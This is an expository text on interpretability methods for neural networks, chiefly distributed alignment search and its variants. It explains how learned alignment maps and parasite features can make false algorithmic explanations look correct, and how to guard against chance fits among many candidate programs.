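The explanations so far mostly refer to whole heads, neurons or connections. But a network can also store a program's variable along directions that span hundreds of neurons, and there are infinitely many directions to try. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, finds such directions by gradient descent. A small change in a direction produces a small change in the network's output, so the search has a gradient to follow, unlike a search over code.

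### How DAS works

1. Write a program for the task and choose one of its variables, such as `left` in the program for (a==b)==(c==d).
2. Choose a layer and token position in the network, and a number of directions, $k$.
3. Draw many pairs of base and source inputs. For each pair, run the program on the base with the variable's value from the source, and record the output as the label.
4. Run the network on both inputs and record the activations $h_{\text{base}}$ and $h_{\text{source}}$ at the chosen place. Replace $h_{\text{base}}$ with $h'$ and let the network finish:

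$$h' = h_{\text{base}} + R R^{\top}(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}})$$

5. Adjust $R$ by gradient descent to bring the network's output closer to the label, keeping the network's own weights fixed.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 over many pairs, then measure the IIA on new ones.

The $k$ columns of $R$ are unit vectors at right angles to each other. $R^{\top}$ measures how far the source and the base differ along these directions, and $R$ converts those differences back into a change in the activations. The result, $h'$, matches the source along the $k$ directions and the base along every direction at right angles to them.

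The two-neuron network for "p and q" is small enough to show a complete swap. It answers True if its two hidden values add up to more than 1.8. Let the base be p=0, q=1, with activations (−0.34, 0.94), and the source p=1, q=0, with activations (0.94, 0.34). To swap p, we need the direction $R = (0.94, 0.34)$:

$$R^{\top}(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}}) = 0.94 \times 1.28 + 0.34 \times (-0.60) = 1.00$$

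$$h' = (-0.34,\ 0.94) + 1.00 \times (0.94,\ 0.34) = (0.60,\ 1.28)$$

These values add up to 1.88, so the network outputs True, although it outputs False on both the base and the source. The program also returns True, because it now has p=1 from the source and q=1 from the base.

DAS has to find this direction, which lies at an angle of 20 degrees. The next table gives the sum after the swap for three angles. The base is the same as before, and the program returns True for both sources, so the sum should exceed 1.8.

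| Angle of $R$ | Source p=1, q=1 | Source p=1, q=0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.54 | 1.88 |
| 20° | 1.88 | 1.88 |
| 30° | 1.94 | 1.71 |

The first pair rules out 0 degrees and the second rules out 30. Between those angles, the sums change smoothly, so gradient descent can search for the direction. Every angle from 14 to 23 degrees gives a perfect IIA for p in this network, so a perfect score doesn't determine the direction exactly.

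In Geiger and colleagues' larger network for (a==b)==(c==d), a search through groups of individual neurons reached an IIA of 0.60 for the program that stores both equalities, compared with 1.00 for DAS.

The researcher still has to choose $k$. With thousands of numbers at each position, trying every value is impractical. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) introduced Boundless DAS, which learns $k$ too. It rotates the whole activation and learns a boundary between the coordinates that belong to the variable and those that don't. The boundary starts blurred and gradually sharpens. In successful runs, each variable took up only 5 to 10% of the coordinates.

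### The algorithm is an input

Someone has to write the program before DAS can look for a place where the network might store the program's variables, so DAS does not discover algorithms. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* describes this strategy as "what-then-where".

Wu and colleagues tested four programs as explanations of Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They asked Alpaca to say yes only if a price was between two given amounts. It answered correctly 85% of the time, whereas all four programs solve the task perfectly.

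| Variable in the program | Highest IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the price is above the lower bound | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Whether it is above the lower bound, and whether it is below the upper one | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| The midpoint of the range | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| The range itself | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

The results favour the first two programs, which are compatible with each other. The learned directions also worked for a price range that Wu and colleagues had not used in training, with an IIA of 0.95. But as Wu and colleagues acknowledge, the experiment only ranks four programs that people had thought of. Alpaca might follow a fifth that would have scored higher.

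A subspace can also have a high IIA for a variable that is more abstract than what the network stores there. Geiger and colleagues studied a BERT model that judges whether one sentence implies another, such as whether "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies "A man is talking to someone in a car". DAS found a subspace with an IIA of 1.00 for the variable "the first word implies the second". A second search inside this subspace found that it split almost perfectly into one part for each word's identity, with an IIA of up to 0.98. BERT apparently stored the two words there rather than the relation between them. The same check on the equality network gave an IIA of about 0.5, so that network seems to store the relation.

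Hypotheses can come from analysis as well as intuition. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) identifies candidate variables in a separate analysis with a surrogate model, then tests with DAS whether the language model uses them.

### Directions without an algorithm

Probes and sparse autoencoders find directions without a program. A linear probe is a direction $w$ and a constant $b$, trained so that $w \cdot h + b$ predicts some property of the input, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. Training a probe does not involve intervening on the network. Muratore and Mathis (2026) note in *Programmable Semantic Interventions* that a successful probe shows that the information is present but not that the network uses it.

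With a probe, the researcher at least has to name the property. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't require even that. It is a small network that rewrites each activation $h$ as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

$$f = \operatorname{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training brings $\hat{h}$ close to $h$ and penalises large values in $f$, so that most of its entries are zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a proposed direction, which people or language models name by looking at the inputs that activate it. These directions are possible variables, but the method doesn't identify which of them matter for a task or how the network combines them.

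### How Llama adds months

Feucht and colleagues used both probes and DAS to conclude that Llama-3.1-8B adds months as ordinary numbers, so that August plus six becomes 14 and then February. Another algorithm was also plausible, because earlier researchers had found that language models represent months as points around a circle. Llama might instead start at August and move halfway around the circle, which gives the same answer.

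Llama's mistakes fit ordinary addition better than movement around a circle. Llama answered every question about months correctly when the month's number plus the number of months added was at most 12, but only 55% of them when the sum was larger. On a circle, four months after November would be no harder to find than four months after January.

Feucht and colleagues then ran DAS separately on four tasks, using 3,584 pairs of prompts for training and 512 for testing. They used only prompts that Llama answered correctly. The program had three variables: the starting value, the amount added and the result. The following IIAs are for the last token, just before the layer 18 MLP for the two inputs and just after it for the result.

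| Task | Starting value | Amount added | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Plain addition | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

Feucht and colleagues describe the input scores on the first three tasks as above 95%, which slightly overstates them. In plain addition, DAS did not separate the two inputs well even with 16 directions, possibly because Llama has already begun to combine them by this point.

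These scores show where the computation happens but don't distinguish the two algorithms, because turning around a circle involves the same three variables. The best evidence came when Feucht and colleagues took the subspaces that DAS had found for the results and copied their contents from questions about months into prompts such as "6+8=". Sums of 3 and 15 always led to different numbers, whereas if Llama had used the circle, both would have become "March" and been indistinguishable. Llama gave the expected sum in over 60% of cases, counting those where its answer was oddly 100 too high, such as 114 instead of 14.

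Probes had found the circle of months in successive layers at the month's own token. At the last token, where Llama computes the answer, they did not reliably find it until layers 22 to 25, well after the result had appeared. This is weaker evidence against the circle than the swaps provide, because the probes searched only the five directions along which the activations varied most.

Feucht and colleagues trained other probes on plain addition and found the sum on several circles at layer 18, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. For example, 14 is at position 0 on the circle with period 2, and at position 4 on the circles with periods 5 and 10. None of the circles had a period of 12 or 7. Moving the activations along these directions changed Llama's answers in all four tasks, so Llama uses them. But Feucht and colleagues had to enlarge the circles to ten times their normal radius, and the method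 still failed on some prompts. The circles therefore don't account for everything that determines the answer.

The 28 neurons that perform the addition are easier to test. Setting them to zero reduced accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%. Setting all the other neurons in the same MLP to zero reduced it to 86%.

The explanation is least convincing for weekdays. The swaps between tasks fit only if Monday counts as 5, a numbering that Feucht and colleagues adopted after seeing the results, but moving activations along the probe directions worked best with Saturday as 0. They acknowledge that they don't understand how Llama numbers the days. They also did not study how Llama converts 14 to February, so the mechanism for the second half of the algorithm is unknown.

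### Finding the inputs on which a program holds

An IIA of 0.78 could mean that a program is slightly wrong everywhere, or that it is right on most inputs and useless on the rest. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, developed a method to find out which:

1. Keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly, and find an alignment for the program with DAS or another method.
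2. Take every pair of inputs and swap the variable in both directions. Link the two inputs if the network matches the program both times.
3. Search for a large group in which at least 98% of the possible links exist. Put the other inputs into a second group, or repeat the search among them.
4. Train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to, and look for what distinguishes the groups.

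Finding the largest group in which every pair is linked is computationally intractable in general, so step 3 uses a greedy search from ten starting points.

Their first test used a version of GPT-2 Small that they had trained to evaluate "(x and y) or z", where each letter stands for a comparison between two tokens. The model was right 99.7% of the time. They deliberately started with a program that had only one variable, the final answer. In layer 7, DAS found a direction for this variable with an IIA of about 0.78.

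The groups revealed what was wrong. In one group "x and y" was always false, and in the other it was always true. Swaps usually worked within a group and failed between groups. This is what we would expect if the direction carries only z. After a swap, the network would combine the base's "x and y" with the source's z, while the program expects the source's complete answer. If z is true in the source, which happens half the time, both give True. If z is false, they agree only when "x and y" has the same value in both inputs. When x and y are each true half the time, the probability of this is $0.75^2 + 0.25^2 = 0.625$. The expected IIA is

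$$0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.625 \approx 0.81$$

which is close to the 0.78 that Li and colleagues measured.

Li and colleagues therefore added "x and y" to the program as a variable. They then repeated the procedure on this variable at an earlier position, which separated x from y and completed the program. They conclude that the network computes "(x and y) or z" rather than the equivalent "(x or z) and (y or z)". This method goes further than plain DAS because researchers can use the failures to work out how to change the program. But a person still has to recognise what distinguishes the groups, and here the researchers already had labels for x, y and z. They describe the method as a structured program search that depends on how the researcher defines the task.

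The method found the limits of an existing hypothesis about a language model, Gemma-2-2B-Instruct. The model read ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and answered questions such as "Who filled the cup?" The hypothesis was that the model retrieves the name by the position of the statement. Only 24% of input pairs had a link. The group on which the hypothesis worked consisted mainly of questions about the first three statements and the last one. A simple rule selecting these four positions gave an IIA of 90% on new inputs, and a classifier using SAE features gave 98%. Earlier researchers had found the same pattern by hand. The groups show that the model needs another mechanism for the middle statements, but they don't identify it.

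The third test looked for the language spoken in a city, using Llama-3.1-8B. A variant of DAS found a subspace with an IIA of only 14.3%. The method then found one group of English-speaking cities and one of Spanish-speaking cities, each with an IIA of about 98%. These high scores mean very little, because the program's output is still "English" after the language is swapped between two English-speaking cities, so a subspace that contained nothing about language would also pass. The groups show that the subspace fails when the language has to change, but they don't show that it works for English or Spanish. The group from the previous test included four different positions, so swaps within it could change the answer.

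The language test also shows a limit of SAEs. A classifier based on SAE features predicted a city's group with 90% accuracy, but the descriptions of the most important features were only loosely related to the languages. Li and colleagues learned more by looking at which cities were in each group.

### Specifying less by hand

Muratore and Mathis replace the program with a list of possible answers and a rule for swaps. Suppose the variable is the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question. The base has the options X, C, P and A, and the source has K, B, Q and D. If the model gives D the highest probability on the source, the swap should make it give A the highest probability on the base, because both are fourth. Researchers don't have to supply the right answers or explain how the model finds them, because the training targets come from the model's own probabilities.

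This matters most when the model is wrong. Muratore and Mathis tested the method on school science questions, of which Gemma-2-2B answered about 80% correctly. In pairs where the model had answered the source question wrongly, a swap made it repeat that wrong choice on the base question in 86% of cases, compared with 72% for a subspace trained on the correct answers. Training on correct answers fits the subspace partly to the task instead of the model.

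With the same data and amount of training, the method performed about as well as DAS on the multiple-choice task. Someone still has to choose the variable, and the list of answers isn't always easy to write. For the carry in an addition problem, the list consists of the sums with and without the carry, so writing it means solving the problem. The method also finds only a subspace. Since the researcher never wrote a program, the result doesn't describe the steps that produce the variable.

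Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026), in *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, try to learn the variables themselves. They assume that the many small parts of a system, such as neurons, influence one another only through a few hidden factors. They also assume that each factor has at least one part that influences only that factor, and at least one part that only that factor influences. They prove that, if the connections between the parts are known, these "anchors" determine which parts belong to which factor.

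In 13 experiments on artificial systems where the factors were recoverable up to a change of scale, the learned factors had an average correlation of 0.83 with the true ones. Random mixtures of the true factors still gave correlations of about 0.64 to 0.70 in the cases where Saulus and colleagues report this comparison, so the 0.83 is less impressive than it sounds. The learned factors also have no names, so a researcher would have to work out what each one stands for before using it in a readable program.

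## How a learned direction can support a false algorithm

DAS adjusts a direction until swapping activations along it produces the outputs that a program predicts. The search can therefore find a direction with high IIA even if the network never computes the program's variable. How easily this happens depends on which alignment maps the search can choose from.

### Any network, any algorithm

DAS uses only rotations as alignment maps, but the definition of causal abstraction permits any reversible function that converts a list of activations into an equally long list of coordinates. The researcher swaps some of the coordinates and then reverses the function. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves that, with this much freedom, a perfect map exists for any network and program that meet five assumptions:

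1. One can number the possible inputs one by one, as with texts and digital images.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
3. In every layer, each possible output has at least one activation that makes the network give it.
4. The network has room for the program: one neuron for each variable, in the right order, and at least one spare neuron in every layer.
5. The network solves the task, so it agrees with the program on ordinary inputs.

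The paper proves that, ignoring rounding, transformers with random weights meet the second assumption with probability 1, even though this assumption looks the most demanding. The researchers also ran 1.28 million inputs through a small trained network, and no two produced the same activations.

The proof defines the map separately for activations that ordinary inputs produce and for those that only a swap can produce. For example, suppose a network adds three whole numbers, and a program first computes $s = a + b$. The map assigns every input a serial number and sets each coordinate to that number. If the input 1, 2, 3 has serial number 17, its coordinates are (17, 17), and if 4, 5, 7 has serial number 42, its coordinates are (42, 42). The first coordinate can stand for $s$ because the serial number identifies the input, which determines $s$.

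Now let 1, 2, 3 be the base and 4, 5, 7 the source. Swapping the first coordinate gives (42, 17), a pair that no input produces, so the map can convert it back into any unused activation. The pair determines the program's answer, 4 + 5 + 3 = 12, so the map converts it into an activation that makes the network output 12. The third assumption guarantees that such an activation exists, and nearby activations give the same output, so an unused one is always available. For a program that adds $b$ and $c$ first, the answer after the swap should be 1 + 5 + 7 = 13, and a different map for the same network gives an activation that produces 13.

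### Perfect scores on untrained models

The theorem doesn't show that gradient descent can learn such a map, so the researchers tested this by training reversible neural networks as maps. On the task (a==b)==(c==d), linear maps reproduced Geiger and colleagues' finding that the IIA falls in the third layer. Nonlinear maps scored nearly 1 in every layer, so the test no longer showed where the network stores the two equalities. The nonlinear maps also reached an IIA of over 0.8 on networks with random weights.

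The program that stores only the first object stayed near 0.5 even with nonlinear maps, probably because the maps were too small, since a map trained on 1,000 swaps instead of 1.28 million reached 0.99 on those 1,000.

Networks with a known mechanism give clearer evidence. The researchers trained one network to compute "(p and q) or (q and r)", where each letter stands for an equality between two objects. With linear maps, this program had a perfect IIA in the second layer, while the equivalent program "q and (p or r)" scored about 0.75. With nonlinear maps, the two programs scored almost the same, although the network had learned only one of them.

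For language models, the researchers used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The program has one variable, which records whether the first or the second name is repeated, and it outputs the other name. The models were four sizes of Pythia, with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Nonlinear maps reached an IIA of 100% on all four before training, when their weights were random and they could not do the task. The theorem does not cover this case, because it assumes that the network solves the task.

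The test sentences were new, but they contained the same names as the training sentences. When the researchers tested with different names, they no longer found a working map for the untrained 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, nonlinear maps still worked perfectly and linear maps fairly well. The map for the untrained model had apparently memorised names. Testing on new names is an easy way to expose this, but new test inputs aren't a sufficient check. The objects in the and/or task were random vectors, and the nonlinear maps hid the difference between the two programs even on objects that weren't in the training data.

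This leaves the choice that the paper's title refers to. A researcher who allows only linear maps may miss a variable that the network stores non-linearly, but one who allows any map can confirm almost any algorithm. The researchers know of no principled way to decide which maps to allow. In the largest Pythia model, the IIA of linear maps rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, which makes linear maps look more trustworthy. But the researchers say they can't justify this intuition formally, and the IIA of linear maps was sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy.

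### Joining two unrelated directions

*Parasite Features* shows that linear maps can also support a false program. This can happen when one direction separates inputs by some property and another changes the output. A linear map can combine the two directions even if the network never does, and the paper calls the result a parasite feature.

A hypothetical language model chooses "is" or "are" to match the subject's number. It also has a neuron that is −3 for masculine subjects and 3 for feminine ones but has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything. The model's activations have the form (gender, number), and the model chooses "are" when the number coordinate is above 0. "The man next to the counter" gives (−3, −1) and "the woman next to the counter" gives (3, −1), so the model chooses "is" for both.

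Suppose someone proposes the program "if the subject is feminine, use a plural verb". They take the man as the base and the woman as the source, and swap along the direction $v = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$:

$$h' = (-3,-1) + \frac{6}{\sqrt{2}}\cdot\frac{(1,1)}{\sqrt{2}} = (-3,-1) + (3,3) = (0,2)$$

The model now chooses "are", as the program predicts. When the base and source are exchanged, the result is (0, −4) and the model chooses "is", again as predicted. But the model never connects gender with number. The swap measures the inputs' combined difference along both coordinates, then divides it evenly between them.

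A simpler test would refute this program, because the model writes "is" after "the woman" when there is no intervention. Parasite features are more dangerous when the false program also matches the model's outputs without intervention.

The rotation works here only because the two genders are far apart. If the gap between them is $d$ and the direction lies at an angle $\theta$ to the gender axis, the swap changes the number coordinate by $d\cos\theta\sin\theta$, which is at most $d/2$. With genders of −0.1 and 0.1, the change is at most 0.1, too little to turn −1 into a positive number. A general linear map doesn't have this limit, because it can measure the difference along one direction, $r$, and write it along another, $w$:

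$$h' = h_{\text{base}} + \left(r\cdot(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}})\right)w$$

With $r = (1, 0)$ and $w = (1, 10)$, the base (−0.1, −1) becomes (0.1, 1), and the verb turns plural.

The paper's theorem gives conditions under which such a map exists. The amplification, here 10, must be large enough for a swap between the classes to change the output, but small enough for a swap within a class to leave it unchanged. Suppose masculine subjects range from −0.11 to −0.09 and feminine ones from 0.09 to 0.11. The smallest gap between the classes is 0.18, so the amplification must be above 1/0.18, or about 5.6. The largest gap within a class is 0.02, so the amplification must also be below 1/0.02, or 50. Any value in between works. The paper proves a similar theorem for rotations, under stricter conditions.

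### Gender, carrying and sentiment in real models

Ordinary language models have directions that separate masculine from feminine subjects, though they have no inert gender neuron. The researchers looked for parasite features in these models using maps only slightly more flexible than those of DAS. Each map rotates the whole activation and then applies a general linear map to just two of the coordinates. The researchers then swap one of the two resulting coordinates.

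They first tested the false rule about gender and verbs. In Qwen2-1.5B, the best swap with a more flexible map multiplied the odds of the verb form that the rule predicts by about 17, compared with about 8 for a plain rotation. In GPT-2 Medium, both kinds of map multiplied the odds by about 12, so ordinary DAS may find parasite features too. For genuine agreement between subject and verb in Pythia-1B, the more flexible maps multiplied the odds by about 74. These figures don't show how often the model's preferred verb changed, because the odds of a verb form can rise 12-fold and still favour the other form.

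The second test used a more plausible program, which other researchers had proposed in a public benchmark for interpretability methods. To add two-digit numbers, the program records whether the ones digits sum to more than 9 and, if so, carries one to the tens. For example, 27 + 64 = 91 involves a carry and 18 + 11 = 29 does not, so swapping the carry from the second sum into the first should change 91 to 81. Llama-3.1-8B gets over 99% of such sums right, but the researchers found no rotation that isolates the carry. The more flexible maps worked well, especially in layer 20, and this result could easily be mistaken for the discovery of a variable that plain DAS had missed.

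Three further checks suggest that it was a parasite feature. In the most convincing one, the researchers trained new maps to make the same swap add or subtract any whole number from 1 to 9. Every map produced the intended change in at least 96.6% of swaps. A carry is always worth 10, so these maps must have linked the carry to an unrelated effect on the output, and the map for 10 may have done the same.

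In another check, the researchers moved randomly chosen prompts to every point on the plane of the two coordinates and mapped how the output changed. For genuine number agreement, singular and plural subjects already lie in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs. The prompts in the carry test all lie in a middle region where the output doesn't change. Whether a sum has a carry determines its position along one diagonal, but moving along the other diagonal changes the answer. The map for gender and verbs shows the same pattern.

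The third check was an ablation. Removing the two coordinates lowered Llama's accuracy from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs of coordinates left it at 99.12%, plus or minus 0.13. Llama's accuracy evidently depends very little on the two coordinates, though the drop is larger than the usual variation among random pairs. The researchers acknowledge that a small drop is only weak evidence that Llama doesn't use the coordinates, because other parts of a model can compensate for the loss. The three checks also don't rule out a real carry variable, which Llama could store non-linearly.

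Testing on new words, which exposed the memorised names, doesn't expose parasite features. In another experiment, Llama read sentences such as "The breakfast was impressive and rewarding" and had to classify the sentiment as positive or negative. The researchers trained a map to connect entertainment with positive sentiment and food with negative sentiment. On nouns and adjectives that the map had never seen, swapping the topic multiplied the odds of the predicted answer by about 37. The directions for topic and sentiment apply to words in general, so a map that joins them also works on new words.

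### The dispute over the null space

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, had already described a special case of this problem. They form a direction from two others at right angles:

$$v = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\left(v_{\text{disconnected}} + v_{\text{dormant}}\right)$$

The disconnected direction distinguishes the two inputs but has no effect later in the network. The dormant direction could change the output but has the same value for both inputs. If the inputs differ by $d$ along the disconnected direction, a swap along $v$ adds $d/2$ along each direction. Only the change along the dormant direction affects the output. The gender example works this way, with $d = 6$.

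Such pairs are probably common in MLPs. An MLP in GPT-2 Small has 3,072 neurons but adds only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 independent directions among its neurons have no effect on its output. These directions span the null space of the MLP's output matrix. On sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi, DAS found a direction in one MLP that seemed to encode the positions of the names, but earlier researchers had found that this MLP contributes almost nothing to the task.

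Makelov and colleagues suggest that the same effect explains why researchers can edit a fact in layers that don't seem to store it. Such an edit makes a small change to a model's weights so that, for example, the model places the Eiffel Tower in another city. A swap along one direction is roughly equivalent to this kind of edit, so an edit could also work through a dormant direction.

The result could also mean that the MLP contains two subspaces that carry the variable but normally cancel each other out, and that the swap changes one without the other. Makelov and colleagues find this implausible because nearly every MLP between two communicating components would need such a pair.

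In a 2024 reply, according to *Parasite Features*, Wu and colleagues argued that using the null space is not a fault in itself, because a network may store a real variable along a direction that lies partly in the null space of a later step. A second small example shows that they are correct. Suppose a network writes the subject's number into two coordinates, so that singular subjects are at (−2, −2) and plural ones at (2, 2), but later layers use only the second coordinate. The direction $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ then accurately describes how the network stores number, although its first component has no effect on later layers.

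We can tell the two cases apart by swapping along each coordinate separately. The table lists the base first. In both networks, later layers use only the second coordinate.

| Swap along | Gender example: (−3, −1) and (3, −1) | Number in both coordinates: (−2, −2) and (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ | (0, 2), plural | (2, 2), plural |
| First coordinate only | (3, −1), singular | (2, −2), singular |
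| Second coordinate only | (−3, −1), singular | (−2, 2), plural |

If the network stores the variable, the swap still works after the null-space part is removed. In the gender example, the swap then fails because the remaining part has the same value for both inputs. Overlap with the null space is therefore harmless as long as the swap's effect doesn't depend on it.

This check is straightforward for an MLP, whose output matrix determines the null space, but harder in the residual stream. A language model needs the subject's gender to choose between "he" and "she", so the gender direction isn't in any null space, even if it has nothing to do with verbs. *Parasite Features* therefore requires only that the two directions be causally unrelated, and notes that this is hard to define. It suggests two signs and treats either as generally sufficient: the properties are unrelated in the training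 data, or moving along one direction doesn't affect how the other changes the output. The first sign is missing for a plausible variable like the carry, so the argument that the directions are causally unrelated depends on experiments.

Makelov and colleagues also used DAS successfully, finding a direction in the residual stream for the names' positions, at a place where earlier work had shown that the model passes this information along. They then confirmed the direction's role with experiments on the components involved. They consider the residual stream less prone to such illusions than the inside of an MLP.

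### Activations that no input produces

Many of these false results depend on activations that the network never produces by itself. The proof of the theorem about unrestricted maps turns every new combination of coordinates into an activation that no ordinary input produces. In the gender example, the swap produces a gender value of 0, which no subject has. A network's response to such activations may reveal little about how it normally works.

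Abnormal activations don't always invalidate a test, since interchange interventions create unusual combinations on purpose. *Parasite Features* cites 2025 work by Satchel Grant and colleagues that divides departures from normal activations into harmless and pernicious ones. A departure is harmless if it lies in the null space, where it can't affect the output, and pernicious if it activates pathways the network doesn't otherwise use. The same concern applies to the enlarged circles in Feucht and colleagues' experiment on months.

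Checking whether activations stay within their normal range would catch some false maps but not all. In the gender example, let a linear map measure along $r = (1, 0)$ and write along $w = (1, 1/3)$. The man's activation, (−3, −1), becomes

$$(-3,-1) + 6\left(1, \tfrac{1}{3}\right) = (3, 1)$$

If plural subjects have a number value of 1, this activation is normal, because "the women next to the counter" would produce it. The swap has replaced the man with several women, although the source had only one woman. The map introduced the change in number.

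### Which of these problems affect programs

Replacing a whole component with a program requires no learned map. Hayes and colleagues' programs return an attention matrix, just as the heads do, so no trained function in between could combine unrelated directions and make a wrong program look right. Abnormal activations can still exaggerate a program's error, and retraining the network afterwards, as Somani did, restores some of the freedom that a learned map provides.

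A test of a program's inner variables has all the problems of learned directions if it uses gradient descent to choose which activations represent a variable such as `left`. Readable code doesn't prevent these problems, because a false rule such as "if the subject is feminine, use a plural verb" can be just as readable as a true one.

Some methods rely less on learned directions. Causal scrubbing can match a program's variables to whole components, and Huang and colleagues' decompiled programs take their variables directly from paths through the network. When a learned direction is unavoidable, researchers can still use the program to design further tests, because it specifies what each variable depends on and which step uses it next. A real carry should depend on the ones digits and affect the step that computes the tens digit, and researchers can test each link separately. In the gender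 example, they would look for a component that uses gender to set the verb's number, and the network has none.

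## Choosing between programs that fit equally well

A search that tries many programs will find some that fit by luck. Suppose it has tried 1,000 wrong programs, each of which agrees with the network on 90% of inputs. The chance that any given one passes 50 random tests without an error is $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5%, so about five will have a perfect score. With 100 tests, the expected number falls to 0.03. If the programs err independently, the best one will still typically match the network on about 98 of the 100 tests, which is about eight percentage points above its true agreement.

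Running more tests is an easy way to rule out wrong programs. If $K$ wrong programs each agree with the network at a rate $q$, the expected number with a perfect score on $n$ tests is $Kq^n$. To keep this below 0.05 at 90% agreement, a researcher needs 94 tests for 1,000 programs and only 160 for a million. Programs that match the network more closely take more tests to rule out. If the 1,000 programs agree with it on 99.9% of inputs, the same standard takes about 9,900 tests. The test inputs also have to be fresh. If a researcher looks at the failures and revises the program, those inputs have helped to choose the new version, which needs to be tested on others.

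For scores without a natural pass mark, such as IoU, researchers can repeat the whole search on copies of the network with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends such tests. The title refers to a brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis seemed to show a dead salmon responding to photographs of people. If the real network scores higher than all of 20 random copies, the p-value is 1/21, or just under 0.05. The test accounts for luck in the search because every copy is searched in the same way. In one experiment, probes on every layer of BERT predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies.

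### Thousands of perfect explanations

Testing on new inputs can't distinguish between programs that give the same output on every input. Many of these programs can also pass tests of the network's internal steps, which are meant to tell them apart. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* examines whether explanations are identifiable, meaning that only one explanation meets the chosen criteria. It uses networks small enough that researchers can check every candidate.

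Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They first looked for circuits that compute XOR perfectly without the rest of the network, then for ways to assign each neuron a logic gate consistent with its activations. They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 536 consistent assignments each, or about 45,500 explanations. They also started from two formulas for XOR and looked for neurons that could represent the formulas' intermediate variables. Both formulas had alignments with an IIA of 1, for a total of 159.

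Two explanations of one circuit in a similar network agree on all ordinary inputs but can disagree after a swap. In both, the last hidden layer stores $u$, which is 1 if the inputs are equal, and $v$, which is 1 unless both inputs are 1. One explanation computes the output as "not $u$" and the other as "$v$ and not $u$". They agree on ordinary inputs because unequal inputs can't both be 1, so $v$ is 1 whenever $u$ is 0. But if we copy $v$ from the input (1,1) into a run on (0,1), both variables are 0, and the first explanation predicts 1 while the second predicts 0. The criterion for assigning gates allowed both explanations because it used only activations that ordinary inputs produce.

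As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the researchers started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from formulas. Training a network on several logic functions at once reduced that number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity.

### Rival explanations of language models

Nobody can list every explanation of a language model, but researchers have found related ambiguities. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, studied two-step questions, such as one about *The Lion King* whose answer is "Scar". Copying the values of 12 neurons from the simpler question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" made three small models prefer "Simba". Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons for each question. Copying all 12 changed the preferred answer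 in 28 cases, where a case is one question on one model. In 17 of these cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer. An explanation that names one such subset as the place where the model stores the intermediate answer would therefore be incomplete.

However, different circuits can implement the same algorithm. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five Pythia models in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, using common tokens for some circuits and rare ones for others. The circuits had different connections, but connections found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance.

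*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) varied the method of analysis and reached a less comforting result. It analysed GPT-2 Small on sentences like the one about Mary and John, using 15,840 combinations of settings taken from published work. Fewer than half of the combinations produced a circuit. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their connections, and their behaviour was almost uncorrelated. The most common conclusion (41%) was that many early-layer components do the task, followed by the conclusion that a few late-layer components do it (28%).

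The two studies are compatible, because Makou and colleagues kept their method fixed. Some of Mahale's settings may also be worse than others, in which case the circuits are not all equally good explanations. But someone who tries several settings and publishes the most convincing circuit has carried out a search, and should correct for luck.

### Whether an explanation has to be unique

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* considers the pragmatic answer that an explanation only has to support prediction and control. For example, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics posit different basic quantities but make identical predictions, so physicists can safely use either to describe the same motion.

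The analogy works only for programs that make the same predictions about everything a researcher plans to do. The two XOR explanations predict the network's answers equally well, so a researcher who needs only the answers can use either, but one who wants to edit $v$ has to know which is right. Accepting several explanations is therefore reasonable as long as the researcher reports them all and states for which interventions their predictions agree. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting the whole set of surviving explanations instead of one chosen arbitrarily.

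### Preferring the shortest program

A common way to break ties is to choose the shortest program. This makes it less likely that a wrong program fits by chance, because there are few short programs to try. Each extra bit of length doubles the number of possible programs, and when wrong programs agree with the network 90% of the time, it takes about seven more tests to offset each doubling.

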